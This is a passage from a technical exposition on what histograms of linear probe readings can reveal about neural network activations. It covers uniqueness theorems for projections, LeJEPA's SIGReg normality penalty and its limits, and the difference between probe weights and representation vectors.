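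Single probes can still determine the points if we use more of them. Let P and Q be distributions on at most s points each, and suppose that they have the same histograms in (d − 1)s + 1 directions, any d of which are linearly independent. If P and Q differ, some point x has more weight under P than under Q. For each direction w, the hyperplane through x perpendicular to w has equal weight under P and Q, so Q must have a point other than x on it. Since Q has at most s points and there are (d − 1)s + 1 hyperplanes, the pigeonhole principle implies that one of these other points, y, lies on at least d of them. Then y − x is perpendicular to d linearly independent directions, so y = x, which is a contradiction. Therefore P = Q. For two points in the plane, the formula gives three directions, as in Rényi's theorem.

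That guarantee covers every set of s points, including one chosen to defeat our directions. If the points are fixed before we draw the directions at random, far fewer directions are enough. Tanguy and colleagues prove that, for any s, d + 1 random directions then almost surely distinguish the distribution from every other, including those not supported on finitely many points.

For each probe direction, every point of an alternative must lie on a hyperplane perpendicular to that direction and passing through one of the original points. Otherwise, the histogram would include a reading that the original points don't produce. If we take one such hyperplane for each of d random directions, they meet in a single point. Unless this is one of the original points, the hyperplanes of the (d+1)th probe miss it with probability one. So the alternative can only contain original points, and because these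 all have different readings, any one histogram determines their weights. With only d directions, there are infinitely many alternatives.

At d = 4,096, this means that 4,097 histograms determine a finite set of activation vectors and therefore its covariance matrix. Finding the covariance from the average squares of the readings took more than eight million directions. Far fewer are enough here only because the method uses exact coincidences between readings. For 10,000 inputs, hyperplanes from the first 4,096 probes meet in 10¹⁶³⁸⁴ points, and the last probe has to distinguish the actual activation vectors from the other points. By a rough count, this would require readings with more than 10,000 decimal digits, whereas a standard 32-bit number holds about seven. Extra directions reduce the precision needed, but a theorem about exact readings gives little indication of how many would be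 enough.

Restricting where the points can lie also helps. Many language models rescale each activation vector to a fixed length before a layer uses it, which places the vectors on a sphere. Fraiman and colleagues cite Gröchenig and Jaming's theorem that two generic hyperplane projections determine any distribution on a sphere or other quadratic surface. "Generic" excludes some pairs, such as the two axes in the plane, which fail to distinguish {(1, 1), (−1, −1)} from {(1, −1), (−1, 1)} even though all four points lie on a circle. The theorem is hard to apply in high dimensions because a hyperplane projection requires joint readings of d − 1 probes.

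### Uniform densities and convex shapes

Suppose that the density has a known constant value inside some region and is zero outside it. In the plane, two histograms can then be enough. *Sets Uniquely Determined by Projections on Axes I. Continuous Case* (Fishburn, Lagarias and colleagues, 1990) answers a question from robot vision by showing that the projections of a disc on the two axes determine it. Any region with the same two projections has the same area and the same average of h₁² + h₂², and a disc centred at the origin has the smallest such average of any region with its area. In d dimensions, the projections on the d axes determine a ball. Fewer than d directions never determine a region, because some direction is perpendicular to all of them and the data contain no information about it.

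Many other regions can't be recovered from their projections onto the two axes. If a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes has two opposite corners inside the region and the other two well outside it, we can move a small disc from each inside corner to a different outside corner. This changes the region but neither projection. Two separate clusters, such as French questions and English statements, can easily be arranged this way.

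Convexity rules out separate clusters. As we saw, Gardner and McMullen proved that a set of directions fails to determine convex shapes in the plane only if all the directions are edge directions of a regular polygon, possibly stretched or sheared. Three directions always fail, because stretching and shearing can turn any three into edge directions of a regular hexagon. Four can succeed. Gardner explains that the cross ratio of four edge slopes of such a polygon,

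(s₃ − s₁)(s₄ − s₂) / ((s₃ − s₂)(s₄ − s₁))

is always an algebraic number, meaning a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. For the slopes 0, 1, 2 and π it is 2 − 2/π, which is not algebraic, so these four directions determine every convex shape. The same four directions determine convex bodies in higher dimensions too, slice by slice, but this takes X-rays along lines rather than single-probe histograms.

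Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two independent features, each evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The activations h = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ then fill a parallelogram whose sides are the representation vectors a₁ and a₂. Because the parallelogram is convex and filled uniformly, four histograms would reveal both vectors, but not which feature each vector represents. With a third feature, the activations fill a hexagon, but not uniformly, so the theorem doesn't apply.

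Real activations are unlikely to be uniform, and by the theorem of Gutmann and colleagues, a finite set of histograms can't confirm that they are.

### Elliptical distributions

A distribution is elliptical if its characteristic function has the form

φ(ξ) = e^(iμ·ξ) ψ(ξᵀΣξ)

Here μ is the centre, the symmetric matrix Σ gives the shape, and ψ is a continuous function of one variable. If the distribution has a density, it is constant on ellipsoids with the same centre and proportions. Gaussians are elliptical, with ψ(s) = e^(−s/2), and so are Cauchy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean.

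Suppose that A = 0 is the only symmetric matrix with wᵀAw = 0 for every measured direction w. Fraiman and colleagues prove that two elliptical distributions with the same histograms in these directions are identical. The condition requires at least (d² + d)/2 directions, the number needed to determine the second moments. In the plane, any three different directions are enough.

The proof first finds the centre. If two elliptical distributions have the same histogram in direction w, then for every t

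e^(itμ₁·w) ψ₁(t²wᵀΣ₁w) = e^(itμ₂·w) ψ₂(t²wᵀΣ₂w)

Replacing t by −t changes only the exponentials. For t small enough that the ψ terms are nonzero, we can divide the original equation by the new one. The ψ terms cancel, which gives μ₁·w = μ₂·w for each measured direction w. These directions span the space, so the centres μ₁ and μ₂ are equal.

We can then move both centres to the origin. The equation for any one direction in which the readings vary shows that ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the same function up to a rescaling of s, which we can absorb into Σ₁. Call this function ψ. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ still differ, then wᵀΣ₁w and wᵀΣ₂w differ in some measured direction. Let a be the smaller divided by the larger, so that 0 ≤ a < 1. The equal histograms give ψ(s) = ψ(as) for every s ≥ 0, and repeating this gives

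ψ(s) = ψ(as) = ψ(a²s) = … = ψ(0) = 1

So ψ is constant, which means that both distributions are a single point at the centre. In every other case Σ₁ = Σ₂.

No smaller number of directions works. With fewer than (d² + d)/2, there is a nonzero A with wᵀAw = 0 in all of them, and replacing Σ by Σ + εA for a small ε gives a different elliptical distribution with the same histograms. (This assumes that the original distribution does not lie within a hyperplane.)

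The theorem requires both distributions to be elliptical. It fails if only one is, as the non-Gaussian density with four bell curves shows. So if an elliptical distribution fits every measured histogram, it is the only elliptical distribution that does, but the activations may not be elliptical.

Histograms of probe outputs can show that a model's activations do not follow an elliptical distribution. All the histograms of an elliptical distribution are symmetric and have the same shape, apart from their position and width. In three or more dimensions, they also never rise away from the centre. A probe that cleanly separates two equally common classes, such as French and English texts, has a histogram with two humps, so the activations on those texts are not elliptical.

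Fraiman and colleagues use the theorem to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. They project both samples onto a suitable set of directions and take the largest gap between the cumulative histograms. They then resample the data to estimate how large a gap chance would produce. Their simulations use samples of 100 to 1,000 points in up to 50 dimensions, where the test needs 1,275 directions. Such a test could detect a change in a network's activations without reconstructing them.

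### Mixtures of Gaussians

If activations form several clusters, a natural assumption is that each cluster is Gaussian. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2024), in *A Cramér–Wold Theorem for Mixtures*, prove that a mixture of at most c Gaussians is determined, among all such mixtures, by its histograms in

(2c − 1)(d² + d − 2)/2 + 1

directions. Every subset of (d² + d)/2 of them must be enough to determine a single Gaussian, which is true of random directions with probability one. For c = 1, the formula reduces to (d² + d)/2. The same number works for mixtures of Student t-distributions, which have heavier tails.

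The proof again uses the pigeonhole principle. Suppose that two different mixtures P and Q have the same histograms. Their difference P − Q is a weighted sum of at most 2c different Gaussians. Let G be one of them. In each measured direction, the weighted sum of the projected Gaussians is zero. One-dimensional Gaussians with different means or variances are linearly independent, so the projection of G must coincide with that of at least one other Gaussian. There are at most 2c − 1 others, so one of them has the same projection as G in at least (d² + d)/2 directions. The projections in these directions determine a Gaussian uniquely, so the two Gaussians are identical, which contradicts the assumption that they are different.

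We have to know a limit on c in advance. Mixtures of Gaussians can approximate any distribution as closely as we like if c is large enough, so without a limit the assumption rules out almost nothing.

In their 2025 paper, Fraiman and colleagues turn the theorem into an estimation method. They fit a one-dimensional mixture to the data in each of many random directions. Because clusters can change order from one direction to the next, they match the fitted components by comparing their estimated weights, means and variances with those from a reference direction in which the clusters are well separated. Least squares then gives each cluster's centre and covariance matrix. Their first simulation used 200 points from two clusters in the plane and 50 directions, although the theorem requires only seven. They warn that the method becomes less stable as the dimension grows.

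### What the answers contain

The table gives the number of single-probe histograms that is enough under four of these assumptions.

| What we know in advance | d = 2 | d = 4,096 | What the histograms then give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many points, fixed before we draw random directions | 3 | 4,097 | the activation vectors |
| At most 10,000 points, chosen by anyone | 10,001 | 40,950,001 | the activation vectors |
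| Elliptical | 3 | 8,390,656 | a centre, a covariance matrix if one exists, and a radial profile |
| At most 10 Gaussian clusters | 39 | 159,422,446 | each cluster's weight, centre and covariance matrix |

In the first two rows, the answer is a set of activation vectors, which still leaves the features to be found.

A mixture can contain more direct evidence about features. If two features are each either present or absent, the activations form four clusters centred on the corners of a parallelogram whose sides are the features' representation vectors. But each cluster corresponds to a combination of features, so the number of clusters grows quickly with the number of features. With 1,000 such features, exactly three of them active on each input, there could be 166 million clusters. At d = 4,096, the theorem would then require about 3 × 10¹⁵ histograms.

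An elliptical fit describes the overall shape of the density but doesn't give a list of features. The radial profile ψ describes how quickly the density falls off from the centre, and Σ describes how much the activations vary in each direction. The long axes of the ellipsoid can't be assumed to be features, because they are always perpendicular and representation vectors need not be. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two independent standard Gaussian features. If their representation vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the activations are Gaussian with variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If the vectors are instead (√2, 1/√2) and (√2, −1/√2), which are about 53 degrees apart, the activations have the same distribution.

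## What random projections reveal about network embeddings

The uniqueness theorems assume exact histograms, but a limited number of inputs gives only estimates. Random directions add to this problem in high dimensions because their histograms nearly always look like bell curves, even when the density is far from Gaussian.

### Why most histograms look Gaussian

We can draw a random direction by setting w = g/‖g‖, where the entries of g are independent standard Gaussians. When d is large, ‖g‖ is close to √d, so the reading w·h is close to g·h/√d, which for a fixed h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ‖h‖²/d. If every activation vector has length σ√d, every reading has variance σ².

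So far this describes one input read along many random directions. A histogram shows many inputs read along one direction, so we also need to know how the readings of different inputs are correlated. Across random directions, the correlation between two inputs' readings is the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors, so orthogonal vectors have independent readings. If most pairs are nearly orthogonal, the N readings along a single random direction behave much like N independent draws from the same Gaussian.

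Persi Diaconis and David Freedman made this into a theorem in 1984. *Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors* (Meckes, 2009) states its two conditions. For every ε > 0, the share of vectors whose squared length differs from σ²d by more than εd must go to zero as N and d grow, and so must the share of pairs with |hᵢ·hⱼ| > εd. The histogram along a random direction then converges in probability to a Gaussian with variance σ².

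Meckes also bounds the distance from a Gaussian at a given d. Suppose the activations have mean zero, and let A be the average of |‖h‖²/σ² − d|, which measures how much their lengths vary. If we pool the readings from all directions, their Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian (the average distance we would have to move each reading) is at most

σ(A + 2)/(d − 1)

For vectors of equal length at d = 4,096, this is about 0.0005σ. The guarantee for a single random direction is much weaker. Its main term is proportional to the largest variance along any direction and shrinks only as d^(−2/13), which is a factor of 3.6 at d = 4,096. If all the variance lay along one direction, every random histogram would be a rescaled copy of the histogram along that direction, whatever its shape.

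Histograms of random probes contain information about the lengths of the activation vectors. Suppose half the vectors have length √d and half have length 2√d. A typical histogram is then a mixture of two bell curves with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2. Reading a few random probes jointly doesn't reveal much more. Meckes proves that joint histograms of j random probes are also nearly Gaussian if j is at most a small multiple of √(log d), and √(log d) is only 2.9 at d = 4,096.

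### Features that random histograms miss

Suppose a layer stores 4,096 independent yes-or-no features, one on each axis, coded as 1 for yes and −1 for no. If yes and no are equally common for each feature, the activation vectors are spread evenly over the corners of a cube. They all have length 64, and the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/64, so the theorem's conditions hold well.

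A probe along any axis has a histogram with two spikes and nothing between them. To see how much of this is visible along a random direction, we can use the excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the readings divided by their squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for two equal spikes. Along a direction w, it is

−2(w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + … + w_d⁴)

which averages −6/(d + 2), or about −0.0015, over random directions. The sampling error is roughly √(24/N), so we would need about 11 million inputs for the difference from a Gaussian to equal even one standard error. A few dozen inputs would make the two spikes obvious along an axis.

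### LeJEPA's test

The most direct use of random histograms on networks is *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), a method for training image encoders. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, the activation vector at its output. Training pulls together the embeddings of different views of the same image, such as two crops. With this goal alone, the encoder can collapse to a useless solution that gives every image the same embedding, or collapse partially and use only some of the embedding's dimensions.

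To prevent collapse, Balestriero and LeCun add a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. They justify this partly by its effect on probes later fitted to the embeddings. For a least-squares probe without a penalty on its weights, the total variance of the fitted weights is proportional to the sum of 1/λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the variances of the embeddings along their principal axes. In two dimensions, variances of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1 give 10.5. This supports equal variances but doesn't require a Gaussian, which they justify with a separate analysis of nearest-neighbour and kernel methods.

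SIGReg tests one direction at a time. Let z₁, …, z_N be the readings of a batch of N embeddings along w, and let φ̂(t) be the average of e^(itzⱼ) over the batch. The Epps-Pulley statistic is

T(w) = N ∫ |φ̂(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² e^(−t²/2) dt

The first e^(−t²/2) is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian. The second is the weight in Balestriero and LeCun's code, which approximates the integral with 17 values of t between −5 and 5. By the Fourier slice theorem, T(w) compares the embeddings with a Gaussian along one line through the origin of frequency space.

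For example, readings of 1 and −1 in equal numbers have the mean and variance of a standard Gaussian, and φ̂(t) = cos t. At t = 0.5 this is 0.878, close to the Gaussian's 0.882, but at t = 2 it is −0.42, compared with 0.14 for the Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun considered matching moments instead, but any finite number of moments leaves the distribution undetermined, and high moments can produce very large gradients. The gradient of the Epps-Pulley statistic is bounded, so one extreme reading can't dominate a training step.

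SIGReg is the average of T(w) over n random directions. The code uses 256 by default, though Balestriero and LeCun recommend starting with 1,024. They justify the method with the Cramér-Wold theorem, which requires every direction. They draw new directions at every training step, which keeps the encoder from converging to a distribution that differs from a Gaussian only by a ghost for a fixed set of directions. In their experiments, 16 directions redrawn at each step easily outperformed a fixed set of thousands.

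### The X-shaped distribution

Balestriero and LeCun tested SIGReg without a network by optimising a set of points directly. They drew 100 points from a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions and changed the first two coordinates to form an X. Each of these coordinates still had a standard Gaussian distribution, and their covariance was still zero. They then used gradient descent to move the points and reduce SIGReg, with 10 new random directions at each step, and the X spread out into a round cloud. They also describe a version with 512 dimensions and 16 directions.

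The result is impressive given how faintly the X shows up along a random direction. We can make an X by drawing h₁ from a standard Gaussian and setting h₂ to h₁ or −h₁ with equal probability. The excess kurtosis along a random direction w is then 12w₁²w₂², which averages about 0.00001 in 1,024 dimensions. The sampling error for 100 readings is about 0.5, so a single histogram would almost never reveal the X.

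However, gradient descent could remove the X even if the test can't detect it. It moves the points to reduce every departure from a bell curve, including departures due to chance, and this may be enough to break up the shape. The experiment therefore shows that the optimisation can remove hidden structure, but not that the test can find it. Also, 100 points span at most 100 dimensions, so even a perfect score could not have shown that the points filled all 1,024.

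### The bound on the number of directions

Balestriero and LeCun also give a theoretical argument that a moderate number of directions is enough. Suppose the readings are exactly Gaussian in n directions. Their theorem bounds the average squared difference between φ and the Gaussian's characteristic function over all directions by a multiple of

n^(−2α/(d−1))

where α is a smoothness index, the order of a Sobolev norm that is finite for the density. They conclude that a number of directions proportional to d is enough when α is large.

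The exponent comes from treating φ at a fixed frequency as a function on the sphere of directions. Its values at n well-spread points determine its components up to about degree n^(1/(d−1)), and smoothness limits the size of the rest. Because the sphere has d − 1 dimensions, the degree grows extremely slowly with n. At d = 512, n^(1/(d−1)) is only 1.03 for a million directions.

To halve the bound, we multiply the number of directions, n, by 2^((d−1)/(2α)). At d = 512 and α = 10, this factor is 2^25.55, or about 49 million, and going from one direction to 1,024 reduces the bound by only 24%. At the same d, the factor is 5.9 for α = 100 and 2 for α = 255.5.

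The claim that about d directions are enough therefore depends on α growing in proportion to d. Balestriero and LeCun argue that networks are naturally smooth and that training towards a smooth target makes the embeddings smoother. Even if they are right, a larger α doesn't necessarily give a smaller bound, because the bound also contains a Sobolev norm that increases with α and a constant that depends on α.

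Their argument based on redrawing the directions is more convincing. At d = 512, determining the second moments takes 131,328 directions, and training with 256 new directions per step draws that many in 513 steps. The encoder changes during those steps, but the supply of directions is clearly not the main limitation. In one comparison on ImageNet, increasing the number of directions from 512 to 2,048 raised a linear probe's accuracy only from 74.2% to 74.8%.

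### Batches that fool the test

The number of embeddings in each batch is a more serious limitation, as Das and Chaudhari (2026) show in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They placed batches of 256 embeddings in random r-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space and used gradient descent to minimize SIGReg. For comparison, they drew 1,000 batches from an isotropic Gaussian and set the test to reject any batch that scored higher than 95% of them.

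The test accepted every optimised batch with r = 48, and these batches scored lower than all the genuine Gaussian ones. It also accepted 90% of the batches with r = 32, in which half the dimensions were missing. Using more directions didn't help, but the test correctly rejected r = 48 when each batch had 1,024 embeddings.

To see why, suppose that the embeddings are Gaussian within the subspace, with variance d/r in each of its directions, so that the total variance is still d. Let P be the projection onto the subspace. The readings along w then have variance

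V(w) = (d/r)‖Pw‖²

For a random unit vector, the average of wᵢ⁴ is 3/(d(d + 2)) and the average of wᵢ²wⱼ² is 1/(d(d + 2)) when i and j differ. Adding these up over the r dimensions of the subspace gives an average of r(r + 2)/(d(d + 2)) for ‖Pw‖⁴. The average of V(w) is 1, which is correct for an isotropic Gaussian, and its variance over directions is

(d²/r²) × r(r + 2)/(d(d + 2)) − 1 = 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2))

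Missing dimensions show up as too much variance in some directions and too little in others. But the measured variance also fluctuates by chance, because the average square of N standard Gaussian readings has variance 2/N. For d = 64, r = 48 and N = 256, the missing dimensions typically change the measured variance by 0.10 (a variance of 0.0101), and chance typically changes it by 0.09 (a variance of 0.0078).

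Neither quantity depends on the number of directions. Das and Chaudhari prove that the expected value of SIGReg is approximately

c₀ + c₁(N − 2) × 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2))

where c₀ is the average for a genuine isotropic Gaussian and comes entirely from sampling noise. More directions give a more precise average for the same batch, but they don't enlarge the contribution of the missing dimensions. Larger batches do.

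With the weight e^(−t²/2), c₀ is about 1.06 and c₁ about 0.12. This gives the following values for the cases they tested.

| Rank r | Batch size N | Amount added by the missing dimensions | Result for optimised batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 256 | 0.31 | all accepted |
| 32 | 256 | 0.93 | 90% accepted |
| 48 | 1,024 | 1.24 | rejected |

Gradient descent can arrange the points so that much of the sampling noise cancels. The total can therefore be lower than for a genuine Gaussian batch when the missing dimensions add less than 1.06. At r = 48 and N = 1,024, they add more than that, so cancelling the noise isn't enough.

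The required batch size N grows with the dimension d. If a quarter of the dimensions are missing, the signal and the sampling noise are equal at N = 3(d + 2). This is 198 embeddings at d = 64 and 12,294 at d = 4,096, and a reliable test would need several times more.

### What the failure means for training

An encoder has less freedom than Das and Chaudhari's optimiser. Training draws images independently, so the encoder can't arrange the embeddings of a particular batch to cancel the noise. It can only change the distribution that all embeddings come from. If that distribution has rank 48, the expected penalty at N = 256 is 1.37 rather than 1.06, so on average the gradient still pushes the encoder to use the missing dimensions, but the push is weak and competes with the goal of matching different views.

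Measurements on trained encoders are therefore better evidence. Das and Chaudhari used the participation ratio

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

which counts the dimensions over which the variance is effectively spread. An isotropic Gaussian in 64 dimensions has a ratio of 64. For an encoder trained with SIGReg on small images, the ratio over 10,000 test images was 22.6 after 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and only about 40 after 200. Sampling error can't explain this, since 10,000 draws from the target would give about 63.6.

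Part of the shortfall may come from the matching goal. Das and Chaudhari show that if all views of an image have embeddings of the same length ρᵢ, the penalty for mismatched views is proportional to the sum of ρᵢ²Dᵢ, where Dᵢ measures how much the views' directions disagree. The encoder can reduce this penalty by giving ambiguous images shorter embeddings. But in an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent. Histograms of random projections mostly reflect the overall distribution of lengths, so they are poor at detecting a dependence between length and direction.

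Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with penalties that enforce its Gaussian target more effectively, by constraining the lengths of embeddings, the angles between them, and the dependence between length and direction. Probe accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet rose from 78.9% to 80.0%. It rose further, to 81.0%, when they gave up part of the Gaussian target by removing the penalty on dependence. This supports their view that Balestriero and LeCun's argument for isotropic embeddings applies to the worst possible task, whereas natural tasks have structure that an encoder can exploit.

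The angle penalty also shows how much easier the problem is with complete embedding vectors. For 256 vectors in 48 dimensions, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least 0.0170, however they are arranged. Random directions in 64 dimensions give an average of 0.0156 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, so the missing dimensions raise the average by at least 11 standard deviations. In this test, the angle penalty rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg had accepted.

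In principle, exact histograms of the same 256 points in enough directions would also determine the points, and therefore their rank. SIGReg loses this information because it only measures how far each histogram is from a bell curve and averages the results. It is also weak at detecting duplicates. Repeating one image in a batch of 256 raises the expected SIGReg by only 0.8%, regardless of the number of directions, but makes the angle penalty about six times as large.

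### A sparse target

Before Das and Chaudhari's paper, Balestriero and LeCun had also co-authored *Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade et al., 2026), which proposes an alternative to the Gaussian target. The paper argues that isotropic Gaussian embeddings are dense (nearly every coordinate is nonzero) and so miss the sparsity found in many efficient representations. Its method passes the embeddings through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and matches them to a target with many exact zeros. Projections of this target don't have a simple formula, so the method compares the embeddings' histograms with those of samples from the target.

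Diaconis and Freedman's reasoning suggests that these histograms carry little direct evidence of sparsity. Suppose each coordinate of the target is a standard Gaussian after a ReLU, so that half its values are zero. Its skewness, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a Gaussian, is 1.64, but the skewness along a random direction in 512 dimensions is typically only about 0.01. Yet Kuang and colleagues found that the share of zeros in trained embeddings closely followed the theoretical prediction. The ReLU probably helps a great deal, because random projections can still measure means and variances, which for nonnegative coordinates give some information about how many values are near zero.

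### Random and fitted directions

A random direction is very unlikely to be close to the direction of any particular feature. At d = 4,096, only about one in seven billion random directions has an absolute cosine similarity above 0.1 with a given direction. Fitting a probe uses labels to search for a direction close to the feature's.

Suppose French and English texts form two equally common clusters whose centres are 8 standard deviations apart, with the same spread in every direction. The histogram along the line between the centres has two widely separated humps, but along a random direction the centres are typically only 0.125 standard deviations apart, and the humps merge into one. Bell curves along a thousand random directions would therefore not be evidence against the existence of a direction that separates the languages perfectly. Meckes applies her theorem to projection pursuit,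 in which statisticians search for informative low-dimensional views of data. Since most views look Gaussian, statisticians have to look for the exceptions.

Searching for a direction also finds structure that exists only by chance. A fitted probe can separate even randomly labeled examples when there are few of them, so two humps in its histogram on the training examples may be due to chance. The histogram has to be made from new inputs. A random direction doesn't have this problem, because it is chosen without looking at the data.

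If the histogram along a fitted direction has two humps on new inputs, the embedding is not exactly Gaussian, because every direction in a Gaussian embedding has a bell-shaped histogram. For a property that half the inputs have, a probe's threshold would normally be at the peak of the bell curve, and 8% of inputs lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of that peak. An embedding that exactly meets LeJEPA's Gaussian target therefore has no direction with a clean gap between the inputs that have the property and those that don't.

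## Whether a probe's direction is the feature's direction

The best direction for reading a feature usually differs from the direction along which the network writes it. A fitted probe's direction therefore does not necessarily show where the network stores the feature, even when the probe makes no mistakes.

### Reading and writing

Suppose that a layer with two neurons produces the activation vector

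h = z(1, 0) + u(1, 1)

where z is the value of the feature we care about and u is the value of something unrelated. The representation vector of z is (1, 0), because raising z by 1 moves h by (1, 0). The first neuron's activation is z + u and the second's is u, so subtracting the second from the first gives exactly z. The probe vector is therefore (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0).

The second neuron contains no information about z, yet its weight is as large as the first neuron's because the probe uses it to cancel u. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give the same example for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). One sensor picks up a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could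 remove the wrong tissue.

Using either vector in place of the other causes errors. A probe along the feature's direction (1, 0) returns z + u instead of z. Adding the probe vector (1, −1) to h raises z by 2 but also lowers u by 1, since (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1).

The angle between the two vectors also depends on the scale of each neuron. If we multiply the first neuron's activation by 10, the representation vectors of z and u become (10, 0) and (10, 1). The probe vector for z becomes (0.1, −1), which is 84 degrees from (10, 0). The probe vector's dot products with the representation vectors are still 1 for z and 0 for u.

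### Class means and the linear discriminant

In practice we have to estimate the representation vectors from labelled activations. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activation vectors of the inputs with and without the feature. If everything else in h has the same average in both groups, it cancels in the difference μ₊ − μ₋, which is then parallel to the representation vector. If z is 1 or −1 in the example, the difference is (2, 0).

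The linear discriminant looks for the direction that best separates the groups. Along a vector v, the gap between the groups' averages is v·(μ₊ − μ₋), and the variance within each group is vᵀSv, where S is the covariance matrix within a group. Up to its length, the vector that maximises the squared gap divided by the variance is

v = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Multiplying by S⁻¹ turns the probe away from directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons.

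Suppose that u is Gaussian with variance 1, and that each neuron also has independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. The discriminant is proportional to (1.1, −1), about 42 degrees from (1, 0). It classifies 98.9% of inputs correctly, compared with 83% for a probe along the difference of means. If the independent noise instead has variance 1, using the second neuron to cancel u adds more noise, so the discriminant cancels less of u. It is then proportional to (2, −1), about 27 degrees from (1, 0). The network writes z along (1, 0) in both cases.

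A penalty on large weights can have the same effect as noise. A penalty that replaces S with S + αI, where I is the identity matrix, turns the probe from (1.1, −1) to (2, −1) when α = 0.9. A probe's direction therefore depends partly on how the researcher set the penalty.

### From a probe vector to a pattern

Haufe and colleagues derived a formula for converting a probe vector v into what they call an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each neuron reflects the probe's reading r = v·h. Assume that h has mean zero, and write

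h = ar + e

where e is uncorrelated with r. Multiplying by r and averaging gives E[hr] = a E[r²]. With Σ as the covariance matrix of all the activations, the left side is Σv and E[r²] is vᵀΣv, so

a = Σv / (vᵀΣv)

In the original example without noise, where z and u are independent with variance 1, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Then Σ(1, −1) = (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, so the formula gives the correct representation vector. For several probes with correlated readings, the patterns are the columns of ΣVR⁻¹, where the columns of V are the probe vectors and R is the covariance matrix of the readings.

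For a linear discriminant, the pattern is always parallel to the difference of means, because multiplying by Σ undoes the multiplication by S⁻¹. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes this as completely removing the influence of suppressor variables, which help a classifier only by cancelling noise, as the second neuron does. So the formula adds nothing if we have the labels and can compute the means directly, but it is more useful when we have a probe and unlabelled activations.

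An auditor could compute the pattern even from separate histograms. If eᵢ is the direction of the ith neuron, the variances of the readings along v + eᵢ and v − eᵢ differ by four times the ith entry of Σv. At d = 4,096, finding one probe's pattern would therefore take 8,192 histograms, compared with more than eight million for all of Σ.

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated recordings from 64 sensors, with a known signal, a strong distractor and noise. The weights of a logistic classifier correlated only 0.44 with the true pattern, or 0.76 with a penalty on the squared weights. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The original weights were also large at sensors that contained no signal, so consistently across repetitions that a significance test would not have exposed the mistake.

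The formula gives a pattern for any probe, but that pattern is the feature's representation vector only if the feature is uncorrelated with the other things the layer represents and the probe extracts it well. For instance, a badly fitted probe that reads z + u/2 has a pattern parallel to (1.5, 0.5), which is 18 degrees away from the feature's vector, (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues suggest checking a probe's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

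If the activations have equal variance in every direction, converting the probe vector to a pattern changes only its length. An embedding that exactly met LeJEPA's Gaussian target would meet this condition.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared classifier weights with patterns in image-classification networks. They inserted concepts such as a timestamp into medical images and took the true direction to be the difference between the activations with and without the concept. The difference of means was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on three datasets, although the classifier separated the images better. This test favors the difference of means because the true direction is itself a difference between activations. Still, it shows that the two kinds of direction differ in trained networks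 as well as in toy examples.

### Different probe vectors with identical readings

Even the best probe for a feature may not be unique. Suppose the activations lie in an s-dimensional subspace of the full d-dimensional space, and let n be any vector perpendicular to that subspace. Then n·h = 0 for every activation h, so the probes v and v + n always give the same readings. The vectors n form a space of dimension d − s.

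If the example had a third neuron that always outputs zero, the probes (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 10) would both read z perfectly, although they are 82 degrees apart. The angle between two probes can therefore be misleading.

The pattern doesn't have this problem, since v and v + n have the same pattern when Σn = 0. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) notes more generally that Haufe's pattern depends on the probe vector only through the probe's predictions.

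A small training set has the same effect as a subspace. After we subtract their mean, 135 activation vectors span at most 134 dimensions, so at d = 3,584 the probe vector can change along at least 3,450 dimensions without affecting any training reading. A penalty on the squared weights sets the vector's components in those dimensions to zero. New inputs usually have components there, so two probes that agree on all the training examples may disagree on new ones.

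### Correlated labels

Let z be 1 for questions and −1 for statements, and let u be 1 for French and −1 for English. If three quarters of the questions are French and three quarters of the statements are English, the average of u is 0.5 for questions and −0.5 for statements. Half the difference of means is then

(1, 0) + 0.5(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5)

which is 18 degrees from the representation vector of z. The estimate has moved towards the representation vector of u, and collecting more texts with the same correlation wouldn't fix it.

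The discriminant also changes, and with noise of variance 0.1 on each neuron it becomes proportional to (0.9, −0.7). Its response to u is 22% of its response to z, up from 9% when the labels are uncorrelated. The probe now scores French texts as more likely to be questions. This improves accuracy on data with the same correlation but reduces it if most of the questions in the test set are English.

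If every question in the data is French and every statement is English, no method can separate the question feature from the French feature. Haufe and colleagues note that we can't determine by analysing the data whether a correlation comes from the system or from the experiment's design. A researcher can remove this correlation by collecting equal numbers of French questions, French statements, English questions and English statements, but she can only do this for properties she thought to balance.

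### The geometry of many features

Now suppose that a layer stores m features, with h = f₁a₁ + … + fₘaₘ, and let bᵢ be the probe vector for feature i. Its reading is

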